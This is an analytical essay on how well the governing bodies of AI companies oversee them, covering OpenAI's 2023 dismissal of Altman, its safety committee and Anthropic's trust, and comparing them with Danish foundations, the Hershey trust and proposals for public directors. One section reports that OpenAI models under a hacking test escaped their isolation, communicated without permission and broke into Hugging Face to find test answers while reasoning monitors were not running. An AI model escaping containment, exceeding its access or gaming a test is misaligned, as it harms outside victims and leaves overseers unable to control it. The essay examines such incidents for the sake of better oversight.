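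## What have trustees done when their authority was tested?

Neither company has published written judgments of that kind, so outsiders can judge the trustees only by their visible actions. OpenAI's trustees dismissed a chief executive and lost the dispute that followed. They have also delayed at least two models without a dispute. They were responsible for overseeing safety in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Anthropic's trustees have chosen directors, but outsiders can see little of their part in the company's main safety decisions.

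### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, recalls their public explanation that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board." They offered no example.

Testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit suggests a slower and more ordinary course of events than some early accounts did. Some of those accounts blamed a secret research breakthrough, and others described a sudden coup by directors who were afraid of AI.

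Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, "for a long time." His document was 52 pages long. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he also confirmed writing a memo to the board in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

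Helen Toner, another of the four, testified that Sutskever's decision to confide in her was a starting point and that no single cause led the board to act. She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight." So the directors thought Altman was making it impossible for them to supervise him.

Altman denied being dishonest, and the trial ended without a ruling on whether he had misled the board.

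WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to review the dismissal, reached a similar view of the cause in March 2024. It found that the directors had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It concluded that they had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that they had acted quickly, without warning important partners or letting Altman respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

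It is hard to separate trust from safety as neatly as WilmerHale did, because directors can do little to oversee safety if they can't believe what a chief executive tells them about a safety review. Musk's lawyer alleged at the trial that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, a California news site, the nonprofit expert David Schizer testified that a board could not accept such conduct, though he did not judge whether the allegations were true.

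### Why the dismissal failed

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. About 90% of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave. Late on November 21 the board agreed to take him back.

Sutskever signed that letter too, and he publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. In 2026 he testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, and he still described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal." At the time, people could easily have taken his reversal as an admission that the accusations were wrong.

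Many people also took the employees' 2023 letter as proof that the staff were devoted to Altman. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI rejected the suggestion that employees had acted for money. A former employee who signed the 2023 letter disputed this in an interview for *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI had been in the middle of a tender offer, in which employees could sell some of their shares, and the former employee said people had millions of dollars at stake. They also said many colleagues already distrusted Altman but believed the company would die if they didn't sign. This is one anonymous person's account of what hundreds of people were thinking, but it fits Sutskever's explanation of his own change of mind.

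### Was the board's power hollow, or did silence waste it?

One common lesson people draw from these events is that the board's legal authority gave it little real power. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but the employees could leave and the investors could fund them somewhere else. The other common lesson is that the board had real power and wasted it by refusing to explain itself. Employees who heard one vague sentence from people they barely knew had little reason to take the board's side.

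Sutskever's behavior is evidence against the view that a better explanation would have saved the board. He knew the case against Altman as well as anyone and still backed down once the company seemed likely to collapse. He also had a lot of money to lose. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* puts his stake at about $7 billion by 2026, though it was worth less in 2023. If many of the staff already distrusted Altman, 52 pages of evidence that he was untrustworthy might not have changed their minds.

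But besides proving their case, the directors could have lined up a successor whom the staff would accept, tried to secure the share sale, and prepared Microsoft for the news. WilmerHale found that they had not expected to destabilize the company. They seem to have prepared the case against Altman much more carefully than they prepared for the consequences of dismissing him.

A board has good reason to be careful about what it publishes. Detailed accusations can lead to a defamation suit and expose the executives who supplied the evidence. Directors who can't give their reasons publicly could still share them in confidence with a few people the staff trust, such as senior researchers.

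The evidence therefore suggests that the directors' power was weak, rather than that their silence alone undid it, but they were partly responsible for that weakness. Their power to dismiss Altman depended on enough people and money staying at OpenAI afterward. Giving reasons would have helped keep them there, but probably only if the directors had also had a convincing plan for the company.

The failure also made investors warier of nonprofit control. In the same letter to the attorney general, OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual structure. SoftBank put in $30 billion but kept the right to take back $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure. The board had used its greatest power once, and within two years investors were making funding conditional on changes to the structure that gave it that power. Anthropic's trustees, whose only hard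 power is over who sits on the board, are presumably aware that investors reacted this way.

### Two delays that nobody fought

The Safety and Security Committee has used its power much more quietly. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had "sort of formally requested" two delays and had met no pushback, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites.

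The committee can require a halt, but Kolter described asking for a delay. If managers always agree to such requests, the committee may have so much authority that it never needs to give an order, or it may ask only for delays that managers can easily accept. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what danger the committee saw, how long each delay lasted and how much it cost. None of this is public, and it is unclear whether the two delays came before or after the October 2025 restructuring.

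A short delay is also a much easier test than the one the old board faced, because nobody loses a job over it and employees have no reason to revolt. The testimony shows that the committee can slow a release when management cooperates, but nobody yet knows what would happen if management refused.

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the business, gave a different impression of the Foundation's role at the same trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said the business "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." He may not have meant to play down its oversight, since the question was about research, but the description was odd coming from the chair of a body that can stop a release.

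### What the committee did before and after the July 2026 break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It meant to isolate the models from the internet, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

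The table combines OpenAI's accounts with Not For Private Gain's review.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices models communicating and reaching the internet without permission | Unknown |
| June 27 | Responders connect suspicious activity to the hacking test but advise that they need not stop it | Unknown |
| Early July | The activity crashes an internal system, and OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | Unknown |
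| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | Unknown |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models did it | Overseeing the company's review and receiving regular briefings |
| July 28 | OpenAI promises to go over the results with the committee | Due to take part in a later review |
| August 18 | OpenAI reveals that it paused some training for two weeks | Not mentioned |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its findings | Not mentioned |
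| September 1 | OpenAI judges that Astra, a new model, has strong enough safeguards for release | Not mentioned |

The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the committee could not use its best-known power, which is to halt releases. Under the restructuring agreements, the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so the tests were still within its remit. But the committee could not question a test unless it knew that something was wrong.

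OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the models' message board, which another team had noticed in late May. If those leaders had not been told, a committee of part-time directors probably had not been either, though OpenAI has not said.

The committee might have prevented the break-in by asking earlier which tests OpenAI wasn't monitoring. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run that software on these tests. The company later concluded that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The public doesn't know whether the committee had asked about unmonitored tests before the break-in.

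OpenAI said more about the committee just after the break-in than it did later. In July it named the committee as the overseer of its review and promised to brief it regularly on the new security controls. When it published its main decisions in August and September, it no longer mentioned the committee. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a costly pause in training, the kind of step a strong committee might demand, but presents it as the company's own decision. The committee may have insisted on the pause, approved it, or only heard about it in a briefing.

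The decision about Astra raises the same question. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release and now believed the safeguards were sufficient. It did not say whether the committee, which oversees such decisions under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, agreed.

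The company also had not updated that framework first, as it was supposed to do before any model reached the critical level. It had promised the update, but Not For Private Gain found in September that it still had not made it. A strict committee could have asked OpenAI to write the rules before applying them. This committee may have asked and been refused, or it may have considered Astra's new safeguards good enough.

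### Who explained the break-in, and to whom?

OpenAI gave a fairly detailed account of the technical failure. It also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behavior and publish their own report. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, called the company's handling of the test "reckless," and complained that it had redacted important details. Representative Greg Casar told the company that its response was insufficient because it had not released the incident logs he had asked for (Casar, 2026).

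Hawley addressed his letter to Sam Altman, and the public explanations have come from the company. The committee does not appear to have given its own. The company can explain what its engineers missed, but only the committee can explain what it asked them and whether it believed their answers.

In September, Christiano (2026), a new member of the committee, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged by how seriously his new colleagues took the issue, but he wanted the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." The committee is hard to judge by that standard because outsiders can see so little of what it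 does.

A month later, three safety researchers appealed to the committee for help. OpenAI had fired them for what it called a "breach of trust," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing and warned the committee that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact. They wanted OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor how its models reason, set clear rules for staff who work with outsiders, and keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company.

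The committee does not seem to have replied publicly. It may have replied in private, and OpenAI may have dismissed the three for good reasons that it could not publish. But the committee had its own reason to care about the outcome, because part-time directors need staff who will tell them what managers leave out. The researchers say that Mikita Balesni, one of the three, had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with members of OpenAI's board. If other employees now think such conversations are risky, the committee will learn less.

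OpenAI has since acted on one of the researchers' requests. On November 16 it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. A week earlier it had introduced a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and on November 18 it published an overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. These steps could help catch the next problem sooner. They will help the trustees most if the outside assessors can report bad news directly to the committee.

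### What has Anthropic's Trust done?

Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023 as an experiment, writing that "we are empiricists and want to see how it works," but three years later outsiders have few results to examine.

The clearest result of the Trust's work is the four directors it has chosen: Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. In the spring of 2026 they briefly filled all four of the Trust's seats and made up a majority of the board, ahead of Anthropic's four-year deadline. Kreps resigned in May. These appointments matter, but they did not test the trustees' authority, because nothing suggests that Anthropic's managers opposed any of them. There is also no sign that the Trust has ever removed a director.

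Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trustees would leave daily decisions and ordinary commercial strategy alone and focus mainly on extreme events and long-range issues. For example, it suggested the Trust could make sure the company's leaders had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that meant not being first to market. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from the Trust's silence about an ordinary product launch. Two of Anthropic's decisions in 2026 were much closer to the purpose it had described.

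In February, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its most powerful models. The company had promised to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its rivals did. It dropped the promise to stop on its own, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful companies kept going.

The trustees should have known about this in advance, because under the version of the policy that Anthropic was replacing, the board approved changes in consultation with the Trust. But consultation did not give the Trust a veto, and it was in a poor position to argue. It had only three members that month, one of whom had joined in January, and none specialized in technical AI safety.

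The trustees' advice is not widely known. They may have agreed with the company, since there is a serious argument against stopping alone. They may have persuaded it to keep some protections it would otherwise have dropped, or they may have objected and lost. If they had strongly disagreed, they could have replaced directors who supported the change, but no director visibly lost a seat over it. The trustees therefore probably accepted the change, or at least did not think it was worth fighting the company over.

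In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), ten days after the share offering closed. He said the purpose was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

The delay is the kind of decision the trustees exist to encourage, but an announcement from the chief executive is weak evidence that they were involved. Amodei may have made the decision himself and told the trustees afterward. The Trust could also have contributed without discussing the delay. At an ordinary company, shareholders might vote out directors who approve an expensive delay, but the directors whom the Trust elects answer to trustees who own no shares. If that made the board more willing to wait, the Trust was working as its designers intended, and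 no meeting or vote would show its influence.

OpenAI's experience is a good reason not to assume that silent trustees are inactive. Without Kolter's testimony, the Safety and Security Committee might seem as inactive as the Trust does now. Trustees who get their way in private have reason to keep quiet about it, because a chief executive may concede more easily when the disagreement isn't public.

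But there would be just as little evidence if the trustees had never asked a hard question. Supporters can credit the Trust with the November delay and critics can blame it for the February change, but neither can prove it. Filling empty seats is one of the few jobs that outsiders can check, and the trustees have been slow at it. That is some reason to doubt that they are much more active in the work outsiders can't see.

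## How have self-appointing foundations performed as owners of other companies?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's trustees have too short a record to show whether a self-perpetuating board gets better or worse over time. But foundations with such boards have controlled some European businesses for generations, and an American trust has controlled the chocolate maker Hershey for about a century.

### The Danish model

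Denmark has enough of these foundations for researchers to study them statistically. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the shipping company Maersk and the brewer Carlsberg. A founder typically gives the foundation a controlling stake late in life and can't take it back. The founder picks the first board, which then usually elects its own successors, although the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of Carlsberg's foundation. Other investors may own shares in the company, but the foundation has no owners.

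The directors of these foundations have little to gain from the company. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, they earned about $13,000 a year on average and got no bonus if profits rose. Their average age was 64, so few were hoping for a job at the company.

A public authority supervises the foundations, but its powers are narrow. It checks that they obey the law and their charters, and it receives audited accounts that must disclose any deal in which a director has a personal interest. It can't overrule business decisions or replace directors for managing badly. It can replace them for gross violations, but Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case serious enough, which involved a foundation set up to escape creditors. Private citizens generally can't sue over mismanagement.

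Several studies have found Danish foundation-owned companies about as profitable as others, although economists would normally expect them to do badly because nobody can dismiss the foundation's directors or reward them for success. The comparison may slightly overstate their relative performance, since foreign buyers tend to take over the most profitable ordinary companies, which then drop out of the data. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found somewhat weaker financial performance at such firms than at similar family firms.

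### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. It estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies and 10% of the others survive beyond the age of 40.

Part of that gap arises because founders often hand a company over to a foundation some 30 years after starting it, so businesses that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Among companies that had already reached 30, 80% of the ordinary ones had disappeared by the age of 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This doesn't prove that foundations keep companies alive, because founders may choose a foundation when their company is already likely to last. Once the researchers adjusted for size and profits, foundation-owned companies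 were not clearly less likely to disappear than family firms.

The study also found that foundation-owned companies borrow less than other companies and keep their managers longer, although their managers are more likely than those elsewhere to leave after a loss. On a broader index of long-term behavior, which runs from zero to one, foundation-owned companies scored only slightly higher than others, at 0.48 compared with 0.46. *Corrigendum* (2019) disclosed that nine such foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the project behind the study. Hansmann and Thomsen's paper belongs to the same project.

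A company's survival and profit are fair tests of the Danish foundation that owns it, because they are usually what the founder asked for. The Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, gives priority to continuing and developing the company, with charity funded from the remaining profits. AI trustees may instead have to give up some of the company's growth for the mission. If they shelved a dangerous but lucrative model, the lost profit would count as worse performance on the measures these studies use.

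There is less evidence on whether foundation-owned companies stay loyal to a wider purpose. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that they kept up their sustainability work during the 2008 financial crisis, when many conventional firms cut theirs. That is encouraging, but a sustainability program costs a company far less than giving up a main product.

### Separate boards and better results

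Hansmann and Thomsen also tested whether it matters how closely a foundation is tied to its company. They studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies that shared no more than two board members with their foundation earned an average of 6.4% a year on their assets, compared with 3.8% for those that shared three or more.

Companies did best when at least one member of the foundation's board, but no more than a quarter of it, also sat on the company's board. That was usually one or two people. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this overlap keeps the foundation informed but still independent.

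They then combined board separation with five other features, such as separate offices and outside shareholders, into an index from zero to five. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 5%. It also raised the odds that the company would replace its chief executive in a given year by a factor of 1.6, and this effect seemed stronger when profits were poor.

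Profits might have caused the separation, since a rich company can more easily afford outside directors and a second office. To test this, the researchers calculated the 1998 index for 84 of the companies. A higher index in 1998 predicted higher profits in 2003–2008, but high profits in 1998 did not predict a high index later. This makes it more likely that governance affected profits, though one year's profits are an unreliable guide. The evidence for board separation apart from the rest of the index was also fairly weak.

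Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which is far more overlap than the most successful Danish foundations have. Anthropic's Trust has no overlap, which may be slightly too little. These comparisons are based on profit. The finding on chief executives is more relevant to AI, because AI trustees might also need to replace managers, and overseers who don't spend their days with managers seem more willing to do so.

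Only six of the 17 Danish savings associations that became listed companies under foundations survived to 2009. A 1988 law had allowed these conversions and required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well. Some of the banks failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and Hansmann and Thomsen report that people partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. Denmark dropped the shared-director requirement in 2011. Sharing directors may not have been the main problem, because these banks also had no famous founder whose wishes the directors felt bound to honor, and the crisis hurt banks of every kind.

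### How Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced the board

In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced an overhaul of Novo Nordisk's board, which showed that a self-perpetuating board can act forcefully. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Forces Board Overhaul, Proposes Ex-CEO as Interim Chair* reports that the foundation holds roughly a quarter of the company's shares but more than 70% of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation similarly combines a minority stake with control over the board.

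Sales of Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drug Wegovy had slowed, the company's share price had fallen, and it had already replaced its chief executive. Fortune (2025) reports that Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair, then joined the company's board as an observer and was due to become a full director the following year.

The company's board and the foundation both wanted new directors but disagreed about how many and how soon. The board's chair, Helge Lund, said in a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) that the board had proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity. The foundation wanted a much larger change. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation*, it hoped to speed up restructuring and restore the company's momentum.

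The board knew it would lose a vote, so on October 21 it called a shareholders' meeting. On November 14, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that Lund and six other directors had stepped down and that shareholders had elected Sørensen as chair.

Replacing seven directors at once deprived Novo Nordisk of their knowledge of the company just as a new chief executive was settling in. Someone with nearly 20 years in the field told Fortune they couldn't recall such a large shake-up at a company of its size.

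Sørensen's position is another concern. He ran Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, and Deccan Herald listed him as not independent when the foundation nominated him. A former chief executive may defend strategies he began, and his colleagues at the foundation may hesitate to criticize a company that he now chairs. The foundation did limit the risk, as its investment company, Novo Holdings, announced that Sørensen would step down as its chair and lead Novo Nordisk's board only temporarily.

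It is too early to say whether the new board will do better. The foundation had enough votes to replace the directors and was willing to use them. It is not yet known whether both are true of Anthropic's trustees. But the foundation was trying to revive sales, so other shareholders stood to gain if it succeeded. Most investors would oppose trustees who replaced directors to delay a profitable model.

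### How politics stopped the Hershey sale

Milton Hershey left control of his chocolate company to a trust that pays for a boarding school for poor children. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reports that the trust held about 30% of the company's shares and more than 75% of the votes. More than half of the trust's assets were in Hershey stock, so a bad decade for the company could have seriously hurt the school. In December 2001, the state attorney general's office reportedly urged the trustees to diversify.

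In 2002 the trustees decided to sell the company. Klick and Sitkoff traced what happened next, along with the share price.

| Date in 2002 | What happened | Closing share price |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 | Last trading day before the news | $62.50 |
| July 25 | The *Wall Street Journal* reveals the plan | $78.30 |
| August 5 | Local protests are growing, and both main candidates for governor oppose the sale | $72.37 |
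| September 4 | A judge temporarily blocks the sale | $72.51 |
| September 17 | The trustees reject every bid by ten votes to seven, just before midnight | $73.81 |
| September 18 | Investors learn that the sale is off | $65.00 |

Mike Fisher, the attorney general and Republican candidate for governor, asked the court to stop the sale because it might eliminate jobs in central Pennsylvania. His office conceded that the trust depended too heavily on one company, but argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so the trustees were not allowed to harm the local community. The trustees replied that a charity benefits the public by doing its own job, in this case caring for children.

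The trustees had the better argument, because their trust deed gave them full power over investments and did not direct them to protect the town. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust* says the attorney general and the courts inverted basic principles of trust law.

The town's fears were still reasonable. A former Hershey chief executive testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and might close the main factory. But the highest bidder, the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, offered $12.5 billion and promised to keep the local factories open. Hershey stayed independent but announced layoffs in 2007.

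Klick and Sitkoff estimate that stopping the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. They compared Hershey's share price with the price expected from ordinary market movements, and they treat its jump in July on news of the sale as a sign that the trustees had been managing their stake badly. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this is one event at one company, and that Hershey outperformed both its industry and the stock market over the surrounding four years. Buyers also usually pay extra for control of a company, so such a jump is weak evidence of poor management, though it is better evidence that the school lost money when the sale collapsed.

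Fisher ran television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election. Ten of the 17 trustees soon left, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. The four trustees who replaced them came from central Pennsylvania. The state also passed a law requiring trustees in this position to consider the local economy and to notify the attorney general before selling.

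A trust for poor children thus came under pressure to serve local workers, who could vote. OpenAI's trustees could face similar pressure, because a decision that protected the rest of the world could eliminate jobs in California or Delaware, where voters elect the attorneys general who oversee the trustees.

### When the same office was more useful

Hershey's trustees also needed oversight. Klick and Sitkoff cite a biographer's finding that the trust's school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, although the trust had become far richer. Enrollment comes closer to measuring the trust's mission than any share price does, and on this evidence the trustees were doing poorly.

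Fortune (2016) reports that the attorney general's office was by then investigating the trustees themselves over excessive spending and had asked three of them to leave because they had served longer than the customary ten years. The board could have enforced that limit itself but had not.

The two sides reached a settlement in July. According to Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016), the settlement limited trustees to ten years of service and capped their pay at $110,000, roughly eight times the average in Hansmann and Thomsen's earlier Danish sample. Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* adds that half the trustees had to leave by the end of 2017 and that the deal set rules on conflicts of interest and expenses.

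The attorney general at the time, Kathleen Kane, was under indictment for leaking grand jury information and lying about it, and her law license was suspended. Her office still completed the settlement, so an enforcer with capable staff can do useful work even under a discredited leader. Kane was later convicted and resigned.

It is fairly easy to judge whether trustees have overstayed their terms or spent too much, and few voters have a stake in the answer. The 2002 sale, by contrast, required a judgment about business strategy in the middle of an election. Denmark's division of labor makes sense given both episodes, because its authority can enforce a foundation's charter but can't block a sale just because voters dislike it. Under the same division for AI companies, an outside enforcer could act on trustees' conflicts of interest and empty seats, but nobody outside the company could correct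 trustees who honestly misjudged a dangerous model.

### What carries over to AI companies

The Danish evidence weakens the argument that self-perpetuating boards inevitably deteriorate, and it supports keeping most trustees off the company's board. Other parts of the comparison are much less reassuring for AI companies.

AI trustees may have to act faster than foundations that own other companies. Replacing Novo Nordisk's directors took 24 days from the announcement of the meeting, which is quick for a large company. In the Hugging Face break-in, only 19 days passed between when OpenAI first linked suspicious activity to its test and when the victim publicly disclosed the break-in. A foundation can usually take several months to correct a slow decline in sales, but AI trustees may have only days, so the power to halt a release or a test could matter more to them than the power to change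 the board.

AI companies also depend much more on outside investors' money. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) notes that foundation-owned companies may run short of capital if they can't sell shares to the public, which would slow their growth. Thomsen and colleagues likewise think the model suits companies that can pay for much of their own expansion. A company that doesn't need investors' money doesn't have to accept their conditions, but OpenAI and Anthropic have needed it.

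AI companies could also do far more harm to outsiders. If Carlsberg's foundation chooses poor directors, the brewer's investors and employees suffer most. Novo Nordisk's mistakes could injure patients, but public regulators must approve its drugs before it sells them, so its foundation is not the last safeguard. Banks are a closer comparison with AI companies because bank failures can hurt depositors, taxpayers and the wider economy. Denmark's foundation-owned banks did much worse than its brewers and drug makers. There were so few of these banks that this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that directors who are good at preserving a business will also be good at limiting its risks to other people.

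The United States has no specialist authority like Denmark's. It has few comparable foundations to supervise, partly because a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares, though Hershey's trust is exempt. State attorneys general provide some of this oversight for the OpenAI Foundation but probably not for Anthropic's Trust. A Danish-style authority could at least have asked Anthropic's trustees about their long-empty seat.

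## Would directors chosen to represent the public do better?

When trustees choose their own successors, nobody outside can replace one who uses poor judgment. One remedy is to let outsiders choose some of the trustees, or some of the company's directors. A director chosen this way to represent the public instead of the shareholders is called a public-interest director. The outsiders could be a government, universities, charities, users, employees or a group of citizens picked by lot.

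### Christopher Stone's public directors

The law professor Christopher Stone made an influential case for public directors in his 1975 book *Where the Law Ends*. He thought that fines and lawsuits did too little to stop large companies from causing harm. Hirschtick (1976) explains why in *Stone*, a review of the book. A fine costs the shareholders money, but the managers who made the decision usually keep their jobs. Prosecuting those managers is difficult because bad news tends not to reach senior people, so they can plead ignorance. Stone wanted the law to change how companies make decisions as well as punish the results.

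Stone proposed "general public directors" for the largest companies, which numbered 262 by 1973 figures. They would work half-time with their own staff, check that the company obeyed the law, and run a hotline for whistleblowers. He also proposed "special public directors," whom courts or agencies would send to companies that kept breaking the law or to industries with a serious problem, such as asbestos. A new federal commission would appoint the general directors, but Stone's reasons for wanting them apply no matter who appoints them.

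OpenAI had the problem Stone described before the Hugging Face break-in. The leaders who handled an outage did not know what another team had already noticed. A half-time director with a staff and a hotline might have heard from both groups.

The consumer advocates Ralph Nader and Mark Green wanted to go further, with a board made up entirely of outsiders. Karmel (1978) describes their plan in *Politics of Change in the Composition and Structure of Corporate Boards*, a speech she gave as a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each director would help ensure that the company made a profit and would also watch over one area of its conduct. Together, the directors would represent shareholders, employees, consumers, taxpayers and local communities.

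### Why the idea did not catch on

Critics asked whom a public director would represent. Shareholders broadly want a return on their money, but the public wants many different things. A cancer patient may want an AI company to move faster, while an illustrator who is losing work may want it to slow down. Stone's partial answer was that the public and well-informed businesspeople would agree on some questions, such as whether to sell a drug with terrible side effects. A public-interest director at an AI company would therefore have a clearer job if the role covered only severe dangers.

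Directors chosen to represent the public would also face divided loyalties, because every director owes duties to the company, including a duty to keep its secrets. Suppose a public-interest director learns that a model has failed a safety test, and the rest of the board votes to release it anyway. Telling the public might break the law, but keeping quiet would mean not warning the people the director was chosen to represent. The company could reduce this conflict by agreeing in advance that the director may take such concerns to a named regulator.

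Public directors might also be isolated. Other directors can settle matters before the meeting and share little with someone they regard as a spy. Stone's remedy was to give public directors time and staff. Karmel reports criticism that a full-time staff for outside directors would be duplicative, expensive and bureaucratic. The expense, at least, matters less for a company that has raised as much money as Anthropic.

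Early experience with a milder reform was discouraging. Solomon (1978), in *Restructuring the Corporate Board of Directors*, studied Mattel, Northrop and Lockheed, which had added outside directors and new committees under court orders. He concluded that corporate misconduct was too complex for changes to the board to solve.

In 1980 Green was arguing for a law that would require independent majorities on the boards of the 800 largest nonfinancial companies. American companies adopted this milder reform anyway. Gordon (2007), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, found that the share of independent directors on large public companies' boards rose from about 20% to about 75% between 1950 and 2005. But independent directors only have to lack close ties to the company, and shareholders still elect them, so the change gave the public no new representative.

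### Nomination by universities or civil society groups

An outside academy chooses the board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls a large company. A scientific academy or a group of universities could similarly name one or two of Anthropic's trustees, and would probably have found the technical AI safety specialist the Trust still lacks.

The legal mechanism already exists. A company could issue a nominating body a share like the one the Trust holds, and the nominators could then dismiss a director who did the job badly. Anthropic's trustees could try a weaker version by promising to fill the next vacancy from an outside body's shortlist.

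Choosing the nominators is hard, because a company that picks a friendly university or charity has indirectly picked a friendly director. AI companies also fund academic research, and the OpenAI Foundation makes grants. A charity that hopes for a grant may avoid nominating someone who would challenge the company. Barring grant recipients from nominating would help, but it might exclude many of the groups that know most about AI.

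### Election by users or employees

Elections would give far more people a say, but two internet organizations found them hard to run well. One was Facebook, which once let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30% took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 of its roughly one billion users voted. Most opposed the proposed changes, which included ending the votes, but Facebook adopted them.

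ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, let internet users around the world elect five of its directors in 2000. About 34,000 people voted. One of the winners, Karl Auerbach, later had to sue ICANN to see its corporate records. He won, but by then ICANN was replacing the elections with a nominating committee. Critics had predicted that public directors would be isolated in this way.

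User elections also have problems specific to AI. One person can open many accounts, and AI agents could make this much easier. A hacker could use a model to attack someone who has never used it and so would have no vote. Users could vote to recall a director, but few would know enough about the director's work to want to.

Employees know much more, and they are often the first to see a failed test. A director they elected would be a natural person to tell. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that did not pass, would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

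But employees' interests can differ from the public's. Many employees at AI companies own shares, and OpenAI's staff had a share sale at stake when they threatened to leave in 2023. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests while worker representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board. Those representatives may not have known about the cheating, but workers, like shareholders, gain when a company sells more cars.

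### Selection by a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, often about 100, whom organizers pick by lot to study a question. Organizers adjust the draw so the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and other respects. Members hear evidence, question experts and talk in small groups before they vote.

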